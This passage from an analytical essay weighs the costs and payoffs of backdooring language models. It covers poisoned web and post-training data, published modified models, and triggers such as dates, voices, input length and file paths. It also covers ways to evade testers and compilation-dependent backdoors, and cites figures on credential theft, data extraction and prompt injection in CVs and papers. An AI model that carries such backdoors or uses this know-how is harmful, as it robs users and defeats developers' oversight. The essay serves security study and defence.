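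Later training didn't remove the backdoor either. After a backdoored model was fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, raised the success rate on ordinary tasks by about ten percentage points but left the attack success rate at 99.6%. The attack survived because an agent can complete a customer's request and leak the customer's details in the same conversation.

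Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned an earlier stage of training to teach two models to send users' questions to a server that the attacker runs. At first the models did so in at most 0.2% of responses. But the server gives correct answers, so responses that used it earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the models used it in 40% to 98% of responses to the training questions and 13% to 30% of responses to unfamiliar ones, although the attacker had not touched the reinforcement learning data or the rewards.

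They also built versions with a trigger. The version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in about 73% of triggered responses to unfamiliar questions, but also in about 7% of untriggered ones. A false trigger rate that high would be hard to hide in a deployed product. The Qwen3-8B version had no false triggers on the test questions, but it succeeded only about 30% of the time.

Unusually, this attack requires the attacker to keep a server running throughout training and deployment, and the server must give better answers than the model does. The researchers used public answer sets with a stronger commercial model as a backup, so a real attacker would be paying to help someone else's training succeed. The developer also has to allow internet access during training and use questions similar to the poisoned examples. When the researchers poisoned only 2% of the earlier data,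 the amplification didn't happen.

In return, the attacker gets early confirmation that the poison has taken hold, which the other methods don't offer. Requests begin arriving at the server before any customer has used the model, and they may contain confidential training material. But they also give the developer an address to block or trace. Lai and colleagues found that general-purpose safety tools missed these requests, but thought a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably notice them.

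### Publishing a modified model

An attacker who modifies an open-weight model doesn't need access to anyone else's data. Several people have demonstrated this at very little cost.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist, spent about an hour and less than $100 training a model to write insecure code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that ten training examples were enough to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. He calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the flaw appears in all kinds of code, the model is easier to make and to catch than one with a true backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a model with a trigger. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the company ran the model in a real coding agent, where it behaved normally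 until the trigger appeared and then stole credentials.

These prices are mainly for renting a graphics processor (GPU), and labour probably costs more. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from February 2025, describes a weekend's work that needed only 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a single day's work. For AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one person altered five models of different designs, and each took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train. All five inserted the payload every time the author asked them to change code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

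If a skilled person's day costs $450 (an invented figure), a backdoor that takes a day of work and $50 of computing costs $500, and 90% of that is labour. Cheaper GPUs would therefore save little, but better coding assistants might save more because they can do much of the work of preparing data and running the training.

Even the $500 figure covers only a demonstration. The people who built these models chose the tool, the task and when the trigger appeared, so the backdoor only had to work in their own setup. A criminal needs it to work on strangers' machines, with software the criminal hasn't seen. In *Kerkoporta*, changing the harness cut the attack success rate by more than half.

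### Getting people to run it

These prices cover only getting the model ready to upload. A stranger's model then has to compete with the original, which is also free and comes from a well-known developer. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that the cheap fine-tuning common in poisoning research is unrealistic, and that nobody is likely to put a model altered so naively into production.

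Many users prefer a stranger's version of a model because they want one that won't refuse requests, which they can't get from the original developer. Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, counted thousands of community models altered to remove refusals, with millions of downloads in total. Such a model would be a good place to plant a backdoor, because users have a reason to choose it over the original and already expect it to behave differently.

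But the total doesn't show how many downloads a new upload can expect. Suppose 5,000 models have 5 million downloads in total. The average is 1,000, but if 50 models account for 90% of the downloads, the others average about 100. An unknown publisher's model will probably be among the others, at least at first.

Download counts also overstate use, because automated systems fetch files too. Carlini and colleagues logged requests for one of their image datasets and found that 2,401 internet addresses requested images in an average month, but only 64 did so in a pattern that looked like a download of the dataset. The gap may be smaller on model hubs, but an attacker who counts every download as a running copy will overestimate N.

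An attacker can also use someone else's reputation to get a model adopted. PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who owned an organisation account on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Employees of a company uploaded private models to the account, apparently believing it was their employer's. The researcher could then alter a model that the company already trusted. The researcher added ordinary malware, but could have used the same access to swap in backdoored weights. This method reaches only one company at a time, so it doesn't scale as a public upload does.

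Uploading a poisoned model is easy. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* describes how researchers at Mithril Security altered a model to state a false fact and put it on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That may be because it is hard to make a poisoned model popular. But Semgrep also says there is no reliable way to detect such a backdoor, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for ordinary malware.

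An attacker who publishes a model also can't choose who runs it. Some people will try it once in a chat window, where it has no tools and can't run commands, and others will run it on a rented machine that holds nothing valuable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that criminals increasingly use models without refusals to power malicious services. An attacker who backdoors one of these models might therefore end up stealing from other criminals, who may have money but are also more likely than most people to be suspicious of free software.

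In the example from the previous section, a fifth of the copies can act, the payload works half the time and each success is worth $200. If the trigger reaches one copy in 100, the average return per copy is

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 = $0.20

If each copy in use is worth 20 cents to the attacker, the $500 model breaks even at 2,500 copies. The attacker loses money on promotion whenever an extra copy costs more than 20 cents to gain. If the trigger reaches half of the copies, each copy is worth $10 and the model breaks even at 50.

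### Which cost dominates

| Route | Access needed | Published price | Delay | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the open web | What any web user has | $60 a year for 0.01% of an image dataset; free edits or comments for text | Probably a year or more | Only the wording of the text |
| Post-training data | A place among a developer's suppliers, or a site or tool that its teacher agent uses | None | Until the developer's next release | The poisoned examples, but not the rest of the training |
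| Published model | An account on a model hub | Under $50 to under $100, mostly computing | Hours or days to make, then however long it takes to find users | Complete until publication, then none |

The main drawback of planting a backdoor through text on the open web is the high chance of getting nothing. The attacker spends little money but waits a long time for a result that may never come, and the payloads tested on web-style text are far from being able to steal anything. Posting much more text would improve the odds but also make the campaign easier to notice.

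The hardest part of poisoning post-training data is getting access to it. Writing a hundred good poisoned examples takes little time, but an outsider might spend months becoming a supplier whom a developer trusts. The outsider would also leave behind contracts and payment records. Someone who already works for a supplier can skip most of that work, so this method suits a dishonest insider far better than an outsider. It could also reach the most people, because a few developers supply the models behind thousands of products.

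Getting people to use a published model is the attacker's largest cost. Halving a $50 computing bill saves $25, the same as gaining 125 more copies worth 20 cents each to the attacker, and leaves only another $25 to save. The attacker can gain much more by finding a model that people want to run, or a trigger that reaches more of them.

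## How a trigger reaches the model

An attacker earns nothing from a backdoor until its trigger appears in the input of a model that a victim is using. The chance of this is t in the profit formula, and it depends mostly on who supplies the trigger. Who supplies it also affects how well the attacker can pick victims and whether testers are likely to see the payload first.

An attacker can use the system like any other customer and type the trigger. To activate the backdoor when someone else is using the model, the attacker can plant the trigger in content the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file in a shared project. The attacker can also choose a naturally occurring trigger and wait for it to appear. It might come from the victim's machine, as a name in a file path or the current date, or from the topic or length of the victim's work.

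| Source of the trigger | How likely it is to arrive | How well the attacker can choose victims | How likely testers are to meet it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker types it | Certain, if the attacker can use the system | Poorly: the victim has to be whoever runs the system or relies on its output | Very unlikely |
| The attacker plants it in content | Depends on whether the victim's model reads that content | Well with an email to one person, poorly with a public web page | Very unlikely, unless they read the same content |
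| The victim's names, files, voice or location | Very likely for people who match, very unlikely for others | Well, if those people use the model at all | Unlikely, unless the testers match too |
| The date | Almost certain, if the model is still in use and can see the date | Not at all | Unlikely before the date, almost certain after it |
| A general property, such as topic or length | Likely | Only through the kind of user the model attracts | Likely, if the tests resemble ordinary use |

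These ratings are judgements, because published experiments rarely measure how often a trigger would reach the model. The first two rows assume a rare phrase, because an attacker who decides when the trigger appears has no reason to pick one that other people might type.

### A planted trigger and a natural one in the same experiment

Hu and colleagues tested a rare trigger string that an attacker would have to plant and an ordinary one that would come up in the victim's own work. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into command-line agents, with example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.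 The payload was a fixed command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The rare string was a run of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text. To imitate planting, the researchers put it in context attached to an unrelated request, such as a chat message or log excerpt. The ordinary string was the name of an AI company inside a file path in the user's own request. The main test used only paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model produced the payload for 92.0% of prompts with these new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the documents, so it had learned the general pattern.

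The table gives the attack success rates after all the post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single encounter with the ordinary string activated the backdoor in the largest model about half the time, compared with less than one time in 50 for the rare string. Results also varied widely between training runs, with the 32-try rate for the middle model and the ordinary string ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

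After 32 tries per prompt, 10.5% of the prompts with the rare string had produced the payload at least once. If every such prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, the figure would have been about 44%. It was lower because most of the successes came from a small group of prompts. An attacker therefore can't assume that a victim who keeps encountering the trigger will eventually get the payload.

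But the two strings were tested on different kinds of requests. The prompts with the ordinary string asked for help setting up software or machines, and downloading and running a script is a normal way to do that. The prompts with the rare string asked for other things, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install something. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

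Hu and colleagues also don't report how the poisoned models responded to setup requests that lacked the company's name. The false trigger rate of at most 0.06% comes from the other set of tasks. Models without poison never produced the payload for setup requests, so the poison was certainly responsible, but the company's name may not have been needed to trigger it. If setup requests alone were enough to set off the backdoor, it would reach many more people, and testers would probably find it quickly.

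An attacker would also need to plant many poisoned documents. The paper equates a poisoning rate of 0.01% with 50,000 documents, so its main rate of 0.1% implies about 500,000. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to teach models to produce gibberish. The style of the documents also mattered. With a second style, the ordinary string succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, even with 32 tries.

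Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger. The finished agent produced the payload for 1.4% of prompts when it had 32 tries at each, and never without the trigger. This was a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. The backdoor survived, but it would be nearly useless to a thief, because at its single-try rate of 0.07% the trigger would have to arrive about 1,400 times for each payload. With 250 documents, no finished agent of any size produced the payload.

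All three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Success rose with size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. Their payload was the same every time, and they don't know whether a model could learn in this way to adapt a command to the machine it is on, or to hide a subtle flaw in code. They counted a success when the command appeared in the model's output, without running it. According to an automated check of a sample, 98.5% of the commands set off by the ordinary string would have worked, as would 93.7% of those set off by the rare one.

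The experiment doesn't show how many agents would ever encounter the ordinary string. It would presumably be common on the named company's own computers. Customers who install the company's software may also have folders with its name, so the trigger could reach many people the attacker wasn't targeting. If the company trained the model itself, its staff would be among the first to use it on those computers, and they might see the payload before anyone outside the company.

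### Triggers that pick out a victim

A trigger can be one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech recognition models, which turn recordings into text, so that they misbehaved only when a particular person was speaking. The attacker controls the fine-tuning but has no access to the victim's audio afterwards. Two minutes of real recordings of a well-known actor, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough to train the backdoor. One model then replaced the transcript with a fixed sentence for 90.2% of new recordings of the actor, and another did so for 97.0%. Their false trigger rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%.

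In a more profitable version, the altered model took whatever the target had said and added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. In a simulated bank, agents that received these transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

Testers would be unlikely to discover this backdoor by accident, because they don't have the target's voice. But the trigger was less precise on some models. One model that processes audio directly produced the payload for an average of 26% of clips in a standard set of recordings of other people, which a routine test would reveal.

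Information a harness gives an agent about its user can also serve as a trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents with backdoors that respond to the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. The number of people targeted might range from the members of a single organisation, for a range of network addresses, to hundreds of millions, for a language.

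An attacker can use a specific trigger to choose the victim, but the victim still has to use the model. In the invented example from the profit calculation, 2,000 copies are in use, a fifth of them can act and the payload works half the time. If one user in 1,000 works at the target company, the attacker can expect 0.2 successes. With a fixed cost of $5,000, the attacker would need a success to be worth $25,000 to break even. An attacker who can get the model installed at that company, for example by working for one of its suppliers, is much more likely to succeed.

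### Dates

A date seems like an ideal trigger because every copy of a model still in use will eventually reach it. The models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to the year in the prompt, and Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in *Sleeper Cell* to an agent that runs commands. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers, to do routine jobs for software developers. When the date fell in a chosen year, the agent was also supposed to send the attacker the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys.

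A model has no clock, so the agent read the date from the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. If the harness left the date out, this trigger would never reach the model.

When the date was right, the agent produced the payload in 99.6% of single tries, averaged over 21 settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The average false trigger rate was 0.7%, with a peak of 2.2% at one of the low settings. Even 0.7% could be a problem for a backdoor with a date trigger, which may have to stay inactive for months, though Pallakonda and colleagues call that rate negligible. If each request carries the same risk, a developer who makes 100 similar requests before the date has about a 50% chance of setting off the payload at least once. The developer might not notice, because the agent almost never mentioned the theft in its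 replies, but the command would still show up in a log.

The training also left other signs. The model's score fell from 81% to 75% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 81% to 57% on a test of truthfulness. But its accuracy on the researchers' own command-line tasks rose from 45% to 88%, so someone who cared only about that kind of work might well prefer it to the original. These tasks were synthetic, like the training data, and involved a single tool, so the results may not carry over to a real developer's requests.

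A later trigger date gives users more time to trust the model but leaves fewer of them, because people move on to newer models. When the date comes, the payload appears on every machine running the model at once, whether or not the machine is valuable. Someone will very likely discover the backdoor then, though it may be too late to help. An attacker who steals passwords from 100 machines in one morning loses less from a public warning that afternoon than one who planned to attack one machine a week.

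Testers can set off a simple date trigger by changing the date in the system prompt. News from after the model's training is harder to imitate. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project that trained models with backdoors that activate on headlines from after the training data ended. Test sets often contain only older events, so they wouldn't include the trigger. But models usually come out some months after their training data ends, so a tester who tried a new model on that week's news could set off the backdoor the day it was released.

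### Length and topic

A model has to track the order of the words in its input, and the signals it uses for this also carry information about the input's length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that the length of an input triggered the backdoor, with nothing unusual in the text itself. They tested four small open-weight models on tasks such as sorting news articles by subject. The attack worked more than 96% of the time, whether the trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or any length above a threshold.

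A trigger that requires an exact length suits an attacker who types the input and can count its tokens. Such an attacker might use it to make a company's chatbot reveal its confidential system prompt. A length threshold can also work on an unwitting victim, because a conversation that continues will eventually cross it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to try to email the whole conversation to the attacker once it was long enough. In simulated conversations, the model did so correctly in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700, and 75% of 32 trials at 700 or more.

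They describe this as a proof of concept. The samples are small, and they checked only that the model wrote the request to send the email, with the right conversation at the start. Whether an email would go out depends on the software around the model.

Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 words, so many real conversations would reach the threshold, but so would many tests, which is a problem for the attacker. A higher threshold would avoid short tests, but a tester who pasted in a long document would still cross it. The behaviour also didn't switch on exactly at the threshold. In the experiment on system prompts, the model revealed the prompt in 15% of trials when the input was four tokens too short, and became fully reliable only three tokens past the threshold. Wen and colleagues point out that testers who know about the attack can look for it by giving the model similar inputs of different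 lengths and watching for a sudden change in behaviour.

A trigger based on a topic gives the attacker a little more choice of victim. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who publishes a model for a particular group, such as livestreamers or people caring for a sick relative. The trigger consists of words that this group would naturally type, and the payload retrieves information about the user from the agent's memory and sends it to the attacker's server. The model's advertised purpose attracts the users who will supply the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to hope that the right people download a general model.

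The trigger can be a single word or a combination of up to five. Zhang and Pei write that longer combinations reduce false triggers, but fewer requests contain all the words. Once the backdoor has fired, the attacker can include the trigger words in the server's replies, so the rest of the conversation doesn't depend on them occurring naturally.

### A phrase that no honest user would type

Suppose a public chatbot has a backdoor whose trigger is a rare phrase. The attacker can open the chatbot and type the phrase, but this puts it only into the attacker's own conversation. Other users' inputs are separate and don't contain the trigger, so t is zero for them, however many millions there are.

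The attacker can therefore gain only from what the payload does in that one conversation. It might reveal something the chatbot's owner wants to keep secret, or make the chatbot do something the owner has forbidden. Many payloads would gain the attacker nothing. For example, Anthropic calls the behaviours in the gibberish experiment "low-stakes", and an attacker who typed the trigger would receive only meaningless text.

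To affect other users, the attacker has to get the phrase into their conversations. If the chatbot searches the web, the attacker could plant the phrase on a page that people are likely to ask about. The attacker could also publish a supposedly useful prompt that contains the phrase and persuade people to paste it in. The trigger is still planted in that case, because the attacker wrote it and the victim enters it unknowingly. Either way, the attack's reach depends mainly on how many of the chatbot's users visit that page or copy that prompt, rather than on how many users the chatbot has.

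Testers are very unlikely to discover the same phrase by accident. They could try ordinary questions for years without typing it, so they would have to rely on tools that try to work out the trigger from the model itself, such as those described in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*.

### Why common triggers get found

According to *BadNL* (2020), a good trigger should rarely appear in clean text, so that the model keeps working normally, but should also avoid rare words, which a person might notice. This conflict is worse for an attacker who can't deliver the trigger, because the trigger has to be common enough to reach victims unaided and will then reach testers too.

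If the trigger appears by chance in a fraction p of working sessions, the probability that somebody meets it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers can encounter the trigger just as victims can. In the invented example from the profit calculation, the attacker breaks even if the trigger reaches one copy in eight. If each copy is used for 500 sessions, the trigger must appear in about one session in 3,700. An organisation that tries the model for 200 similar sessions before adopting it has about a 5% chance of encountering the trigger. If 20 organisations do this, the chance that at least one encounters it is about 66%. They might still miss the payload, or it might fail, but the attacker needs to escape detection every time.

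Unintended victims increase the attacker's risk of getting caught. Suppose there is a 1% chance each time the payload appears that somebody notices and reports it. An attacker who reaches ten valuable machines and no others has about a 10% chance of getting caught. If the trigger also fires on 90 machines with nothing worth stealing, the chance rises to 63% and the income stays the same.

The attacker therefore needs a trigger that is much more common in real use than in testing. Herley's criminals similarly needed signs of a viable target that were far more common among viable people than among everyone else. A future date meets this requirement until that date arrives. A company's name in a file path may also meet it, if testers work on machines full of made-up folders.

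The way a model is run can also hide a backdoor during testing. Companies often test a model before they compile it, which means converting it into a faster form. Compiling slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that depend on those differences. Their models gave correct answers when uncompiled and the attacker's answers when compiled, with an average success rate of about 90% on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Testing the compiled version would remove this blind spot. The attacker also still has to get the right input to the model, because one version of the attack works only on inputs the attacker chose in advance, and the other needs a special trigger added to the input.

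Combining conditions makes a trigger more selective but also less likely to occur. Wen and colleagues trained a model to respond only when a particular word appeared in an input above a certain length. At first the word alone was often enough to set off the response, and they had to add many near misses to the training data before the model responded only when both conditions were met. An attacker could use such a combination to keep the backdoor from activating in short tests, since many standard tests are public and anyone can see how long their questions are. The attacker would find it much harder to learn what strangers will type or what is on their machines.

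## When the attacker supplies the input: chat services and automated screening

Organisations often use a model to screen insurance claims, job applications and suspicious computer files, and the person who submits one may gain a lot from the model's decision. If that person has planted a backdoor in the model, they can put the trigger in what they submit, so t, the chance that the trigger arrives, is 1. They can also profit from the payload, because the organisation acts on the model's output.

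The hard part is getting the backdoor into the right model. A thief who publishes a backdoored coding model can rob anyone who happens to use it, but a dishonest claimant needs the backdoor to be in one particular insurer's model. For a single screening system, the profit formula becomes

profit = q × n × s × v − F

- q is the chance that the backdoor is in the model this organisation uses.
- n is the number of documents the attacker can submit before someone catches on.
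- s is the share of those documents for which the trigger changes the decision. A claim that the insurer would have paid anyway doesn't count.
- v is the value of each changed decision, and F is the fixed cost, as before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's model approves small claims automatically and a fraudster submits false ones for $2,000 each. The trigger raises the share approved from 40% to 90%, so s is 0.5. If the fraudster can submit 20 claims before the insurer notices, the backdoor adds $20,000 to their expected takings. With a fixed cost of $5,000, they break even when q is 0.25. q might be close to 1 for someone who works for the company that builds the insurer's model, but one in 1,000 for someone who uploads a model to a public hub and hopes this insurer picks it. The backdoor would then add $20 to the uploader's expected takings.

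The entries in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What the model screens | Worth of one wrong decision | How often the attacker can repeat it | Chance of getting a backdoor into that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a platform | Usually a fraction of a cent | Millions of times, from throwaway accounts | Low, but higher if the platform retrains on users' posts |
| Insurance claims and payments | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | A few times for each identity | Low for outsiders, high for a dishonest supplier |
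| CVs | A better chance of an interview | Once per vacancy, at many employers | Low, because employers use different systems |
| Research papers | A better chance of publication | A few times a year | Very low if each reviewer picks the model |
| Possible malware | Potentially thousands of dollars, if the file then reaches many machines | Until an analyst examines one of the files | Low, but higher if the vendor retrains on submitted files |

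If each post earns a spammer an extra tenth of a cent by staying up, the spammer needs five million posts to recover $5,000. All of them contain the trigger, so a moderator who identifies it can delete them together. A malware author might need only one file to get past the model, since that file can infect many customers of the same security product. But such products usually also monitor what a program does when it runs, so getting past the model may not be enough.

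### Applicants and authors already try to fool the software

People hide text in documents to influence screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for text that a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text was only extra material such as lists of skills. The study's percentages imply that about 140 CVs, or 0.07% of the total, contained instructions to the model. The job site Indeed puts the share of its CVs with injections at 0.01% or more, according to *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026).

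The hidden instructions are prompt injections, so they are evidence that applicants have a motive to cheat, not that anyone has planted a backdoor. The motive is older than language models, because applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019. In the dataset with the longest history, the rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect it fell because applicants had become more worried about getting caught. The team found no sign of the computer-optimised injections that researchers study. Applicants used text that anyone could write, so it is hard to imagine many of them training a model.

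An applicant can gain a lot from a small change to a CV. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked models to rank ten equally qualified candidates after adding a sentence to one CV. With DeepSeek-V3.2, that candidate rose about four places on average, nearly as far as a candidate in the middle can rise. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up 0.6 places for a sentence of praise and 2.4 for an explicit instruction. But the more candidates did this, the less it helped, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 the benefit almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. A secret trigger would avoid this problem only while few applicants knew it, so it would lose value as the attacker sold it to more of them.

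A higher rank also doesn't guarantee a job. Suppose the trigger raises an applicant's chance of getting a job from 10% to 15%, and the job is worth $10,000 more to them than their current one. The trigger is then worth $500 per application. To recover $5,000, the applicant would need ten suitable vacancies at employers that use the backdoored model.

In July 2025, Lin found 18 papers in an open online archive with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, most of them asking for praise (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Some people defended such instructions as traps for reviewers who break the rules by using AI, but Lin replies that a trap doesn't need to ask for a good review. The near-identical wording suggests that authors copied the instructions from one another. Lin found none in published, peer-reviewed papers at the time, but Retraction Watch's *‘Give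 this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that they have since appeared there. Taylor & Francis retracted one such paper in November 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a US litigant without a lawyer had also hidden prompt injections in court filings and hid more after being caught.

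These attackers put their own names on the document, which a spammer doesn't have to do. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, can punish prompt injection by rejecting the author's other submissions too. It would presumably treat a backdoor at least as harshly.

An author can also reword the paper's abstract, which is much cheaper than planting a backdoor. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that doing this, without changing the science, improved AI reviews in about 38% of cases. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and the author didn't need to know which model the reviewer used. Even a backdoor that always worked would have to be in the reviewer's model about 38% of the time to do as well.

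### Whether the backdoor could be in that model

Authors can't choose their reviewer's model. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by ICML's organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on using language models. So papers reach models, but often ones that individual reviewers have picked. A conference that runs one model on every paper would be an easier target. AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference, added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). But Lin writes that these reviews gave no scores and people still made the decisions, so corrupting one would have gained an attacker less.

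Job applicants have a similar problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues assume that applicants know automated screening is common but can't examine or query the system an employer uses. An applicant in that position can't check whether the system has the backdoor before relying on it.

Still, a model from an outside organisation can end up in a screening system. To build a detector for hidden instructions in CVs, Augey and colleagues at Indeed downloaded two small models from Hugging Face that other organisations had trained to recognise prompt injections. Fine-tuning them for CVs cost $1 to $2 per run and changed less than 1% of the parameters, leaving the rest as published. Nothing suggests that either model has a backdoor. If one did, the backdoor could make the detector miss an injection, but the attacker would still need the injection to work on the model that assesses the candidate.

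Fine-tuning a model for screening may not remove a backdoor. Wen and colleagues took a model that revealed its system prompt when the input reached a certain length and fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The attack still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model. This backdoor leaked the prompt rather than changing the model's verdicts, but one that Kurita and colleagues planted in an older language model did change verdicts on film reviews after the victim fine-tuned it.

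### Getting a company's training data out of its chatbot

A trigger typed into a public chatbot affects only the attacker's own conversation, but that is enough if the attacker wants to extract information stored in the model's weights, because every conversation uses the same weights.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests an attack of this kind. The attacker publishes an open-weight model with a backdoor that makes it repeat user queries it was trained on. A company fine-tunes the model on its own private queries and answers, then offers the resulting model to the public. Without access to the company's data or the fine-tuned weights, the attacker can use the service like any other customer, enter the trigger, and get back some of the company's queries.

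The researchers tested this on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The company's private data was either 5,000 general examples or 5,000 that included finance questions. Almost none of the queries in these examples had appeared in the attacker's own training data. When the attacker had to guess how the queries began, the best attack recovered 76.3% of them word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the figure reached 94.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In one comparison on a smaller model, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

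Recovering these shares of the dataset took a very large number of tries. The researchers collected 2,000 responses for each opening word that seemed to be real, and tested up to 300 words. Testing only the 50 most common words recovered more than half the queries in many cases, but could still take 100,000 responses. At one per second, that is about 28 hours of nearly identical requests, which a company could notice or block with an ordinary usage limit. The attacker also gets many invented queries mixed in with the real ones.

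More fine-tuning made the leak worse, since the model memorised the company's queries more thoroughly. Adding safety training didn't prevent the leak. A training method designed to protect privacy did, but it cut the model's accuracy on mathematics by at least two-thirds. A protection with a much smaller drawback is to train the model to produce only the answers and not the queries. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that this made extraction infeasible, because the model no longer memorised the queries. Several popular training tools include the queries by default, so the attack depends on companies keeping that default.

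One published model can leak data from every company that fine-tunes it. Developers often say which model they started from. For cases where they don't, the researchers added a second hidden response that identifies the attacker's model. It appeared in 99% of outputs from one fine-tuned model and 81% from another.

It is less clear who would buy the data. A competitor could rebuild the dataset by asking a strong model to answer the stolen queries. At an invented price of $2 per query, 76.3% of 5,000 queries would have cost about $7,600 to collect, but a buyer would probably pay much less for a stolen and incomplete copy. Customers' personal details could be worth more, perhaps for extortion. Passwords and access keys would be easier to sell, but *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor in the weights is poor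 at capturing random strings like these, and it puts its own attack in the code distributed with a model instead.

The payoff also depends on the publisher's reputation. Many companies fine-tune a well-known developer's models, but the developer would lose far more than $7,600 if anyone discovered the backdoor. An unknown publisher has little to lose, but it also has few companies to steal from because few fine-tune its models.

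### Who would pay for a jailbreak backdoor now

An attacker might also want a chatbot's help with something it normally refuses to do. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) demonstrates a backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. The attack poisons a common form of post-training in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chat model trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The attacker is one of the people comparing answers, who writes harmful requests containing the trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better.

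With only 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at telling harmless answers from harmful ones fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished chat model required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That is about 2,100 comparisons in the dataset used, a lot for one dishonest worker to contribute unnoticed. The result also assumes that the developer reuses the attacker's requests in the last stage of training.

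Delivering the trigger is easy here, but the market for jailbreak backdoors has shrunk. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, cites a cost of less than $200 for removing the safety training from an open-weight model. Most buyers don't have to spend that, because people have already published thousands of models without refusals. A jailbreak backdoor is worth paying for only in a closed model that does the buyer's job much better than the free ones, and only if ordinary jailbreaks don't work on it. The provider may also run separate filters on the model's answers, and the backdoor wouldn't switch those filters off.

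The trigger is hard to sell more than a few times because any buyer can pass it on for free and the provider can block it once it becomes known. The seller needs a few buyers who will pay a lot for brief access, and few ordinary criminals will do that.

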